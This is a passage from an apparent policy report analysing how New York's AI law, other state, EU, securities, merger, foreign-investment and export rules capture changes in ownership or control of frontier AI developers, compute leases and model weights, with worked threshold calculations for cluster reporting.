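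Federal anti-money-laundering rules avoid this problem by covering control as well as ownership. According to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026), a bank must generally identify each individual who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer's equity, and one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing the customer. If New York required both disclosures, Anthropic might have nobody to name as an owner, but it would almost certainly have to name a senior executive.

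Counting votes seems the better reading of section 1428, though a court could reasonably decide otherwise. Anthropic could avoid the argument by listing Founder LLC, whose share it has already described to investors. The list would still omit the company's seven members, unless DIGIT treated the founders as a group acting in concert. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would probably not appear under either reading, despite its power over the board.

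SpaceX raises the same question. Elon Musk has most of its votes, so he belongs on the list if votes count. If only the economic stake counts, he belongs there only if he owns at least half of the company's value.

### Leases and licences

Section 1428 doesn't mention compute leases or licences of model weights. The table applies the statute to events in 2026 as if it had already been in force.

| Event in 2026 | Would the developer have had to renew its statement? |
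|---|---|
| SpaceX buys xAI in February | Probably, because xAI's owners change |
| OpenAI and Microsoft make Microsoft's licence non-exclusive in April | No, because OpenAI still owns the models |
| Anthropic rents the first Colossus site in May | No |
| Anthropic creates the founder share before its listing | Probably, if votes count as an interest |
| A new company agrees in October to buy $63 billion of chips and lease them to Anthropic | No |
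| Anthropic lists its shares in November | Possibly, and the new list of owners would be shorter |

New York's law would have required disclosure of xAI's new parent company, even though Musk stayed in control, but not of Anthropic's use of a competitor's chips for much of its work.

Some licences of weights do trigger another duty under the Act, because its definition of deployment includes making a model available to a third party to copy or modify. If Birch gives Dogwood, the defence contractor, the weights of a model that Birch hasn't released to anyone else, Birch has to publish a transparency report by the time it hands them over. The Act makes an exception if the main purpose of sharing the model is to develop or evaluate it.

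That report must cover the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but it doesn't have to name Dogwood. If Birch later gives the same weights to a second contractor, it doesn't have to publish anything new. Readers of the report would know that the model was available, but not how many organisations could run it without Birch's help.

The Act requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. It has no specific notice requirement for transfers that the developer approves, although these can give the recipient the same practical powers as a theft.

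### What DIGIT could add to the form

DIGIT may be able to close many of these gaps without new legislation. Section 1428 lets it prescribe the form and require further information, and section 1429 lets it make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with California, where the responsible agency has no comparably broad rulemaking power.

The choice of questions also affects when developers must file again, because a material change to any information on the form triggers a new filing. For example, the form could ask each developer to name its three largest compute suppliers and every outside organisation that holds a copy of its weights. Replacing one of those suppliers, or sending a copy to a new partner, could then require a renewal without any change to the statute.

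A developer might challenge these questions by arguing that the Act is about catastrophic risk, not supply contracts. DIGIT could reply that the Act explicitly covers how a developer stores and uses its models, and that it can't assess those risks without knowing who has the weights. The outcome is hard to predict. DIGIT's questions would be much easier to defend if they asked for the size of each owner's stake, the votes attached, the name of any model that had been transferred, and the buyer, because these narrower questions only add detail to matters that section 1428 already covers.

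The portal's form may already have fields for some of this information, so a company should use both the form and the statute's list.

DIGIT will also have to check the ownership lists it receives, and it can't rely on a federal register of owners to do so. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, has permanently exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners under the Corporate Transparency Act, as Orrick's *FinCEN Permanently Lifts Certain Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains. If a private developer leaves an investor off its list, DIGIT may have to learn of the omission from a former owner, an employee or a rival.

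### How affiliates bring a developer under the law

New York and California both include affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer exceeds the $500 million threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Affiliates include the developer's parent, its subsidiaries, and other companies with the same controller. A small developer can therefore become a "large" one when another company buys it.

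The date on which an acquired company becomes a large frontier developer depends on whether its new owner's past revenue counts. Suppose Birch has trained a frontier model but earns only $100 million a year, and Elm, which earns $50 billion a year, buys Birch in June 2027. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, when the two companies were separate. If Elm's 2026 revenue counts anyway, Birch becomes a large frontier developer on the day of the purchase and must have a statement on file to keep operating its model in New York. If the test includes only the revenue of companies that were Birch's affiliates in 2026, Birch stays below the threshold until 1 January 2028.

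The second reading would let a frontier developer go about six months without naming a powerful new owner. The first reading fits the law's aim better, because Birch can use Elm's money and staff from June.

Affiliation also depends on control, which New York's Act doesn't define. Elm clearly becomes an affiliate if it buys all of Birch. If it buys 30% and supplies all of Birch's computing, the parties could dispute whether Elm has control, and DIGIT would have to decide whether contractual influence counts. This question doesn't affect developers whose own revenue is far above $500 million, because they are covered anyway.

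### California, Illinois, the EU and Congress

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Morrison Foerster confirms that it doesn't include New York's disclosure filing, so a developer can change owners or sell a model without filing an ownership notice under it. If a new owner materially changed the developer's safety framework, the developer would have to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days, which might be the first sign of the new owner that California officials got. If the framework stayed the same, the developer wouldn't have to publish anything.

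Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes it as similar to California's law, with independent safety audits added. Neither The Paypers nor Infobae mentions an ownership filing or explains how Illinois treats affiliates. Short news reports could omit either point, so a developer operating in Illinois would need to check the statute to know whether it must file anything.

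The EU AI Act's notification duty depends on a model's capabilities, for which the Act uses training compute as a proxy. Under Article 52, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test for "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The duty applies regardless of revenue, so providers don't need to add up their affiliates' revenue.

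Article 52 doesn't require a second notification when the provider gets new shareholders or sells the model. A sale could also leave doubt about who the provider is. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A company that buys a finished model and sells it under its own brand doesn't clearly fit that definition, so it's unclear whether the buyer would notify the Commission.

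A 2023 U.S. executive order required companies to report who owned and held certain model weights, but it is no longer in force. We have so far found no evidence that the House's FRONTIER Act of July 2026, or any later federal bill, would require notice when a developer or model changes owners.

Federal policy may instead remove the one existing filing requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that New York's and California's laws could be prime targets of an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The White House's policy framework also calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development. If section 1428 were no longer in force, developers in the United States would have no known duty under any AI law to report a new owner.

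## What securities, merger, investment and export rules already report

A company that does not have to report a change in control under an AI law may still have to report it under older securities, merger, foreign investment and export laws. The table shows the main American and British rules. All are in force except the export rule in the last row, which the US government has suspended. A "public company" is one that reports to the SEC.

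| Rule | Trigger | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, contracts | A public company signs, amends or ends a major contract | The contract is material and outside the ordinary course of business | Four business days afterwards | SEC | A summary at once, and usually the contract later, sometimes with redactions |
| Form 8-K, control | Someone gains control of a public company | Power to direct its management, through votes, contract or otherwise | Four business days afterwards | SEC | The whole report |
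| Schedule 13D | An investor who may seek influence buys voting shares | Over 5% of a registered class | Five business days afterwards, and two for later changes | SEC | The stake, the investor's plans and related contracts |
| Schedule 13G | A passive investor or institution holds voting shares | Over 5% of a registered class | Five business days for passive investors, 45 days after the quarter ends for most institutions | SEC | The stake and the holder's name |
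| US pre-merger notification | Someone buys voting shares or assets | Over $133.9 million in 2026, with extra size tests up to $535.5 million | Before closing, followed by a wait of usually 30 days | FTC and Justice Department | Usually nothing |
| CFIUS review | A foreign investor gains control of a US business, or certain rights in a sensitive one | No minimum stake for control | 30 days before closing if filing is mandatory | A committee led by the Treasury | Usually nothing |
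| UK National Security and Investment Act | Someone buys into a company in a sensitive field, such as AI | Over 25%, over 50%, or 75% or more of shares or votes | Before closing | Cabinet Office | Orders that block a deal or attach conditions |
| US Affiliates Rule (suspended) | An exporter sends controlled goods or technology to a foreign company with blacklisted owners | Those owners hold 50% or more in total | Licence needed before export | Commerce Department | Usually nothing |

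### Securities filings

An American public company files a Form 8-K to report important events between its quarterly reports. If someone takes control of the company, it must name the new controller and explain how they gained control, what they paid and where the money came from. A notice of a change in control over frontier AI could usefully include the same details.

The SEC's definition of control includes control by contract, but it concerns control of the company filing the report. Anthropic's lease gave it a large share of control over the Colossus cluster but none over SpaceX, so the part of Form 8-K on changes in control didn't apply.

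Schedules 13D and 13G report only who owns a public company's voting shares. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic Class N shares, which carry no general vote. An investor who can convert other securities into voting shares within 60 days must count those voting shares as owned, but Class N shares generally convert only on a sale to an unrelated buyer. Amazon and Google therefore probably don't have to file, even though each owns more than 13% of the company. An unrelated buyer of Amazon's entire stake would receive voting shares and have to file within five business days.

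This weakens the most likely reason for New York's 50% threshold for public developers, which is that large shareholders already report their stakes elsewhere. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed both stakes, but the company's later annual statements only have to list large holders of voting shares.

Anthropic's founders differ because they also own ordinary voting shares. If their agreement makes them a group, their shares are counted together, and they should have to report the combined holding because it exceeds 5%. People who held shares before a listing generally have until 45 days after the end of the quarter to file, so the founders' Schedule 13G would be due in mid-February 2027. It would name the group's members but wouldn't have to describe how they decide their votes.

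These filings don't cover private companies such as OpenAI. A private company that sells shares sometimes files a Form D, which gives the amount raised and the names of executives and directors but doesn't name the investors.

### SpaceX's unfiled contracts with Anthropic

In May 2026, SEC staff asked SpaceX why it hadn't filed its compute contracts with Anthropic. SpaceX's answer determined how much outsiders would learn when the companies later changed the terms.

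SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the SEC reviews such offerings in private. National Law Review's *The SEC's Review of SpaceX* reports that SpaceX submitted a confidential draft on 30 March and received the staff's first letter on 24 April. That letter contained 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in a recent Deloitte survey. Three more rounds followed. In a 29 May letter, which Cape Fear Advisors quote, the staff mentioned Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month and asked "what consideration you gave to filing this agreement".

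The question concerned Item 601(b)(10) of the SEC's Regulation S-K, which requires companies to attach their material contracts to their filings. Contracts in the ordinary course of business are exempt, with four exceptions:

- contracts with insiders, such as directors or major shareholders
- contracts on which the business substantially depends
- purchases or sales of property and equipment worth more than 15% of the company's fixed assets
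- important leases of property that the company itself occupies

SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that the Anthropic agreements were ordinary-course contracts and that none of the exceptions applied. According to Cape Fear Advisors, they gave two reasons why SpaceX didn't substantially depend on the agreements. The first was that SpaceX could easily move the chips to other customers or its own models, because frontier computing was scarce. The second was that either side could leave on 90 days' notice, which SpaceX considered "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

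#### Whether the reasoning holds

SpaceX had a good case in June. The regulation's example of dependence is a continuing contract to sell "the major part" of a company's products or services, but SpaceX also sold rocket launches and satellite internet. The claim about demand also soon looked right, because on 5 June, four days after the letter, Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic. Google was probably getting newer chips, but SpaceX would still have had little trouble finding another customer for the chips Anthropic was renting.

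Cape Fear Advisors argue that SpaceX did depend on the contract, because $15 billion a year was large compared with its total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. That comparison overstates the dependence, because it compares income from a new business with revenue from a year before that business existed. Quarterly payments at the June price would have been about 26% of SpaceX's revenue of $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

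The argument from the customer's right to leave on 90 days' notice is weaker. A short notice period limits how much future income the contract guarantees, but the company can still depend heavily on that income, and the dependence is riskier because the customer is free to leave.

It was also early to call the contracts ordinary. Such contracts are routine for a cloud company, but SpaceX had been one for only weeks, since its AI unit began renting computing to Cursor in April.

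SpaceX also benefited from being able to cite both a long contract and a short one. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its headline on the monthly fee and end date in the prospectus. Eight days later, Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* quoted Musk saying that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years". Both descriptions could be accurate, but investors had reason to want the contract text.

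By October it was harder to justify not filing. The revised terms no longer let either side give notice before 2027. SpaceX's largest customer, which it called "Customer B", accounted for 19.5% of its revenue in the second quarter and 34.5%, or about $5 billion, in the third. SpaceX's computing division had revenue of about $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, so Customer B probably accounted for about two-thirds of the division's revenue.

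If SpaceX's other income stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would account for about 49% of SpaceX's revenue under the higher fee due from December, or about 43% with Google's contract added at its full price. Either share is close to "the major part" of what SpaceX sells, so an answer that was reasonable in June might not be in the first half of 2027.

SpaceX may have privately reconsidered the question and reached the same conclusion. It could still make its best argument, that the chips would be easy to rent to someone else.

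#### What the classification kept out of view

The same test decides whether a company must report later changes. Form 8-K covers signing, amending and ending a "material definitive agreement", and an ordinary-course contract counts as one only if it falls under an exception in Item 601(b)(10). If SpaceX was right about the original contracts, it didn't have to file a Form 8-K for them, and it wouldn't have to file one for an amendment or a notice of termination unless the contracts had come under an exception by then.

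SpaceX filed no Form 8-K when it and Anthropic revised their agreements, although Anthropic's possible spending more than doubled. In July, Cape Fear Advisors had expected any material change to the arrangement to appear in a filing, with an amendment or termination reported promptly on Form 8-K.

SpaceX did file a current report on its agreement to buy Cursor for $60 billion, roughly half of Anthropic's maximum spending under the revised terms. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), dated 16 June, includes the long merger agreement as an exhibit, so investors could read it within days. Cape Fear Advisors counted ten of SpaceX's current reports between the June prospectus and the end of October, and only this one used the item for new material contracts. SpaceX's disclosure of its larger arrangement with Anthropic remained a few sentences about cloud customers in general.

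SpaceX's quarterly reports showed that the company relied on one large customer. American accounting rules require companies to disclose when a single customer supplies 10% or more of revenue, but let them omit the customer's name. SEC rules required the name if losing the customer would seriously harm the business, until a 2020 revision replaced that requirement with a general duty to discuss dependence on customers.

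Customer B paid about $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter, which is between the June price and the price expected in December. This supports Bloomberg's report that Customer B was Anthropic. SpaceX's report also mentions a "Customer A", which accounted for 16.6% of revenue. A reader can't tell from that label alone whether Customer A is buying computing or rocket launches.

The revised terms appeared only in Anthropic's registration statement. The SEC's test is how important a contract is to the filing company, so two parties to the same lease can have different disclosure duties.

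Filing the contracts as exhibits would have helped more than publishing the price. They might have shown whether SpaceX could suspend service, whether Anthropic could sublet the chips, and what either side could do if it suspected misuse. SpaceX could have redacted terms that were both immaterial and commercially sensitive, but it couldn't properly have redacted a material right to take back the cluster.

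#### Finding the letters

The correspondence is on EDGAR, the SEC's free database, under Space Exploration Technologies Corp., company number 1181412. EDGAR labels staff letters UPLOAD and company replies CORRESP. The staff's letter of 29 May has accession number 0000000000-26-005505, and the Form 8-K of 16 June has 0001628280-26-043411. Readers can check for changes in the contracts in the risk factors and the notes on customer concentration in each quarterly report (Form 10-Q).

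SpaceX went public on 12 June, but the SEC didn't release the letters until 13 July, too late for anyone who bought shares at the offering. *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) explains that such letters stay confidential for at least 20 business days after an offering takes effect. The wait can be longer. Letters for the software company Figma appeared nearly two months after its listing.

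It isn't clear how much of the public description of the Anthropic deal resulted from the SEC's questions. The 29 May letter treats the monthly price as one of several revisions SpaceX made in response to an earlier comment. National Law Review is more cautious, because the companies signed the deal during the review and SpaceX might have described it anyway. SEC staff did at least ask about the contract, which no agency would have done if SpaceX had stayed private.

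### US pre-merger notification

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before a large purchase and then wait, usually for 30 days. The threshold rises most years and has been $133.9 million since February 2026. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so that amount would have bought less than 0.01% of the company. Almost any important investment in a frontier developer exceeds the threshold, so whether the investor has to file depends mainly on the exemptions.

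One exemption covers investors who hold no more than 10% of the voting shares and do not intend to influence the company. Another covers shares that carry no vote for directors, so a supplier can invest billions in a developer without filing. Converting non-voting shares or notes into voting shares can require a filing. For example, Broadcom might have to file if its Anthropic notes became voting shares.

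An investor that has already filed may not have to file again for years. Suppose Elm, the cloud company, files before buying 6% of Birch for $6 billion. If it files for the right threshold, it can generally raise its stake to just under 25% over the next five years without another notice. The merger agencies might therefore never learn of an increase from 6% to 11%, which was enough for a presumption of control in the Federal Reserve example because Elm also sold Birch so much computing.

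Under the Act's measure of control, the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls Anthropic and the founders don't. A company controls another if it holds at least 50% of the other's voting shares, and the rules weight each class of shares by the number of directors it elects. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, which gives it about 57%, although it needs someone else's approval for one of the four. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote for the other three directors, which gives them about 21%. If the only question on a notice form were "who controls the company?", lawyers who used different statutes could give different answers.

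Ordinary leases and supply contracts generally don't count as purchases of assets, so the Colossus lease wouldn't have needed a filing. A licence can count if it stops even the owner from using what is licensed. If Birch gave Fir the sole right to use and sell its model, Fir might have bought an asset under the Act, but if Birch could still use the model itself, Fir probably wouldn't have to file, however much it paid.

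### Foreign investors in the United States

The definition of control used by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) would suit an AI notice rule better than most. CFIUS defines control as the power to decide important matters for a business, whether or not anyone uses that power. It can come from a majority or a dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal arrangement to act together. Important matters include selling or leasing the main assets, ending significant contracts, appointing senior managers and deciding how to handle secret technical information.

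Control doesn't require a minimum percentage, but ordinary protections for small investors don't count as control. For example, an investor who can only veto the sale of the whole company wouldn't normally control it.

CFIUS can also review a long lease if the tenant makes nearly all the business decisions as though it owned the business. For example, if Cedar is foreign and leases Alder's whole data-centre business for 15 years, including its staff and customers, CFIUS could review the lease. It would have a much weaker basis for review if Cedar only rented the chips and Alder kept running the business.

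CFIUS can also review investments that fall short of control if the American business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investment must also give the investor access to secret technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or some say in important decisions. A frontier developer would probably qualify because of the personal data it holds, if not because of its technology. So a 2% stake with a board observer could come under review, while a 9% stake without any of these rights might not.

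Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. Companies file because clearance protects a deal from later challenge, and the committee can investigate unreported deals. Filing is mandatory in two main situations. The first is when an investor at least 49% owned by a foreign government buys 25% or more of a sensitive business. The second is when the business makes or develops technology that would need an export licence to go to the investor, whether or not a government owns part of that investor.

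GIC, which the Singaporean government owns, has invested in Anthropic. The funding round it joined in February raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, or about 8% of the company, so no investor could have bought 25% in that round. Whether CFIUS had any reason to look at GIC's investment depends on the rights that came with the shares, which a list of shareholders wouldn't show.

The bigger gap is that CFIUS covers only foreign investors. SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google are all American, so CFIUS cannot review most of the contracts between them.

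### Britain's mandatory AI category

The UK's National Security and Investment Act applies to domestic as well as foreign buyers. A buyer must get approval before its stake in a company working in certain sensitive fields passes 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. It also needs approval for a smaller stake if the votes would let it pass or block any class of resolution. A notifiable purchase completed without approval is void, a far stronger sanction than New York's $1,000 a day.

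AI is one of the sensitive fields, but the 2021 regulations limit it to companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A developer whose model finds software flaws would probably be covered under the cyber security part, even if it trained the model for general use. A landlord with a building full of chips wouldn't fall into the AI category, but might fall into another. The government consulted on changes to these definitions in 2025, so the wording may have changed.

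Suppose Birch is British and works on cyber security. Elm must notify the government if it raises its stake from 22% to 26%, but not if it stays at 22% and becomes Birch's only supplier of computing. Ministers can still call in a deal that gives a buyer material influence over a company, but only if they learn of it.

The Act also lets ministers review transfers of assets, including software and other valuable information. In July 2022, the government used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, even though the deal involved no transfer of shares. Ministers could also stop a developer from licensing its model weights if the deal raised a security risk and had enough connection with the UK. But notifying the government of a licence is voluntary, so a recipient could copy the weights before the government knew about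 the deal.

### Export rules and the 50% test

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 and suspended it that November for a year. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS extended the suspension on 9 November 2026, one day before the rule was due to take effect again. The suspension now runs through 10 January 2027, and the rule will return after that unless BIS acts again.

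Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the suspension's end date to the trade truce between the United States and China, under which China suspended its limits on exports of rare earth minerals. BIS hasn't decided whether to change the rule, and it put off considering the public comments it had received. Exporters therefore can't tell whether they will need to apply the rule in January 2027.

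The Affiliates Rule would close a gap in the American blacklists. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to a company on the Entity List, but an unlisted subsidiary can escape that requirement. The rule would extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50% or more. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20%, which together reach the threshold even if the owners are unrelated.

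The rule also counts indirect stakes, applying the 50% threshold at each step instead of multiplying the percentages. In the earlier chain of 70% and 60% stakes, the rule would cover both the Singaporean holding company and the British customer if the company at the top were on the Entity List.

The test depends on ownership alone. As the National Law Review points out, a listed party that owns less than 50% of a company could control it through board seats or management rights without bringing it under the rule. A listed party could therefore own 49% of a foreign data-centre business and choose all the jobs that ran there, and the rule wouldn't automatically apply. The rule also excludes American companies, even if listed parties own most of them.

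The rule wouldn't create a register either. Exporters would have to investigate who owns their customers and apply for a licence if listed owners' combined stake reached 50%. If a customer's owners changed after the chips arrived, the rule wouldn't require the new owners to tell BIS. Crowell & Moring advise that exporters must still follow up warning signs about listed owners and keep records during the suspension.

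US export rules for some advanced chips already depend partly on who owns the buyer. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licence requirements to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent were in China or certain other countries, wherever the buyer was located. A Chinese company couldn't avoid the restriction just by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. But the requirement applies to the sale of chips, and renting time on a cluster doesn't by itself count as exporting a chip.

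In January 2025, BIS also issued a rule to control the export of the most advanced private model weights. The Commerce Department announced in May, before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

### What the filings catch and miss

These rules protect investors, competition or national security. They can reveal a change in control over frontier AI, but usually only if the change involves a foreign investor or a large purchase of voting shares. The table assumes that Birch is a private American developer and that everyone else is American unless otherwise noted.

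| Event | Likely filing | Would any agency know beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Elm buys 30% of Birch's votes | US pre-merger notification | Yes |
| A foreign government's fund buys 30% of Birch's votes | Pre-merger notification and probably a CFIUS declaration | Yes |
| Elm buys non-voting shares worth $20 billion | None, unless the purchase is material to Elm's own investors | No |
| Alder, a public company, leases Birch its whole data centre | Form 8-K, if the lease is outside Alder's ordinary business | No |
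| Birch lets Cedar decide what runs on most of those chips | None | No |
| Birch gives Dogwood a copy of its weights | None | No |
| Birch's chief executive removes everyone else's access | None | No |

The last three events can give someone the power to train or run a frontier model, and no filing would reveal them. Even if Birch were a public company, it would have to report the deal with Cedar only if the contract was material and outside its ordinary business, and it could use the same arguments as SpaceX.

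Federal law keeps pre-merger filings confidential, and two appeals courts ruled in 1985 that the FTC couldn't share them with state attorneys general. Presumably the FTC couldn't share them with DIGIT, New York's AI office, either. In 2025, Washington and Colorado addressed this problem by requiring companies with certain ties to the state to send the state attorney general a copy of the federal form.

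New York could require frontier developers and their buyers to do the same for DIGIT. The companies would already have prepared the form, so the extra cost would be small. DIGIT would usually learn of a large share purchase about a month before it closed, but would still have to ask separately about leases, licences and access to weights.

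## Choosing thresholds and triggers for a notice

Someone drafting a new rule to catch what these filings miss has four separate choices to make:

- how large a cluster or model must be before anyone has to report
- how much control must pass to someone else
- which event starts the duty to report
- whether the notice comes before or after that event

An office that gets too many notices could easily make the mistake of raising the size threshold when the problem is a trigger that covers every minor contract amendment.

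### The 2023 executive order and the Commerce proposal

The fullest American precedent is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Developers of the most capable models had to report who owned and who possessed the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

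Asking about ownership and possession separately was sensible. If Birch, the AI developer, owns a model and Dogwood, the defence contractor, has a copy, a question about ownership alone would not identify Dogwood.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

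The order also required Commerce to propose a rule making cloud providers report any foreign customer that trained a large model. Foreign resellers of their services would have to supply the same information. The reseller provision is unusual because most current filing requirements don't cover resold computing power.

Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September BIS, its export-control bureau, proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October if they planned a covered training run or a new cluster in the next six months. BIS would then send questions, including who owned and possessed the weights, and companies would have 30 days to answer. For seven quarters after reporting something, a company with no new plans would have to confirm that it had none. Confirming would take little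 effort, and it would be a safeguard because a company hiding a new cluster would have to lie instead of staying quiet.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the rule would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time.

#### What the proposal would have caught

The Colossus lease shows how the quarterly timetable would have worked. Anthropic announced the lease on 6 May 2026. If it was already planning the deal on 15 April, it would have had to tell BIS then, three weeks before the announcement. If the companies arranged the whole deal after 15 April, the first notice would have been due on 15 July, and BIS might not have had detailed answers until mid-August. By then, either company could have given notice to end the lease.

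Anthropic could also have argued that it didn't need to report at all, because the proposal covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster but didn't define possession. A tenant with sole use of the chips arguably possesses them, but so does the landlord who runs the building. SpaceX wouldn't have had to report giving up the use of its chips, because the proposal had no trigger for giving up a cluster.

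Selling a model wasn't a trigger either. If Birch sold its weights to Fir, Fir might never have to report anything, and BIS would learn of the sale only if Birch was still answering BIS's questions because of a training run or cluster.

#### Comments and the end of the proposal

The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) is the most useful comment on transfers. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, wanted a register of large clusters that listed individual chips. Chipmakers would report large sales and their buyers, and cloud providers would report the number and type of chips they had. Companies with clusters would also report large purchases, so that BIS could track resold chips.

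That would have covered sales of compute well but leases less well. SpaceX didn't sell Anthropic any chips, so the Colossus deal wouldn't have changed a register of chip owners. The institute also wanted cloud providers to check the identity and intended use of large domestic customers. The provider might then have recorded Anthropic's name, though it wouldn't necessarily have reported it to BIS.

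The institute also pointed out that important developments can happen within days, between quarterly reports. It asked for notice within one week when a model showed unexpected dangerous abilities. The same reasoning applies to sending a copy of the weights, which takes hours.

Omaar (2024) argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that computing thresholds might miss capable models and burden open-source projects. This is a good objection to using training compute to measure danger, because a later developer may get the same abilities with much less computing. It is weaker against a threshold for computing clusters in a rule about who controls compute, because that threshold measures the asset being controlled.

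The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. BIS had not issued a final rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* reports that a general freeze on new regulations then paused both this proposal and the one for cloud providers. Some Republicans in Congress had also objected to the legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure industrial supplies for national defence. A new federal rule would have a stronger legal basis if Congress passed a law specifically authorising it.

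### How many chips make 10^20 operations per second

The usual unit for comparing clusters is Nvidia's H100 chip. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article II*, which defines terms for a proposed AI treaty, gives its speed as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is just under 10^15, so the conversion is simple:

10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

A threshold of 10^20 therefore means about 100,000 H100s. The first Colossus site had over 220,000 Nvidia chips when Anthropic rented it, so it was well above the threshold if those chips were at least as fast as H100s. The site used a little more than 300 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts, a figure regulators could use to roughly identify sites from permits and satellite images.

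#### Number formats

The conversion depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and developers already do some training with 8-bit numbers. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds for the H100 and the newer B200.

| Chip and number format | Operations per second | Chips needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | About 101,000 |
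| H100, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | About 51,000 |
| H100, 8-bit with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | About 25,000 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | About 44,000 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | About 22,000 |
| B200, 4-bit | 9 × 10^15 | About 11,000 |

Sparsity doubles a chip's advertised speed by skipping zeros in specially arranged data. The BIS proposal excluded it but didn't specify a number format. Suppose Birch rents 30,000 B200s. They can do about 6.8 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit numbers, or 1.35 × 10^20 in 8-bit numbers. Only the 8-bit figure is over the threshold, so Birch would prefer to use the 16-bit one.

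American chip export rules avoid this problem with a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 990 × 16 = 15,840. With 8-bit numbers, the chip is twice as fast but each number is half as long, so the score is almost the same. A notice rule could set its threshold at 1.6 billion on this scale, which is about 100,000 H100s whatever number format the developer uses.

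#### Splitting a site

Under the executive order, the machines had to be in a single data centre and connected by a chain of links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Suppose Alder, the data-centre company, puts 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings ten miles apart. Each building can do about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, so neither is large enough to require a report, even if one training run uses both.

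BIS dropped the single-site condition and raised the minimum link speed to more than 300 gigabits per second. Alder's buildings would count as one cluster of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second if the link between them exceeded that speed. Alder could still avoid reporting by using a slower link, since some training methods need to exchange data only occasionally.

The broader definition could also count a large cloud company's whole network, with dozens of data centres joined by fast links, as one cluster even if thousands of unrelated customers use it. That would reveal little about who controls any important part of the network. It would be better to add up the computing power that one company and its affiliates can direct, across all sites and contracts. Three leases for 40,000 H100s each would then count as one holding of 120,000.

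#### Whether the threshold should be lower

The Future of Life Institute calculated that a cluster running at 10^20 operations per second could do 10^26 operations, enough to train a model at the order's threshold, in 11 days. It suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a more appropriate threshold for clusters, because a cluster of that size could do the same work in roughly a quarter of a year. Both calculations assume the chips run at full speed. Large training runs usually reach perhaps 40% of that, so the larger cluster would take about a month and the smaller one most of a year.

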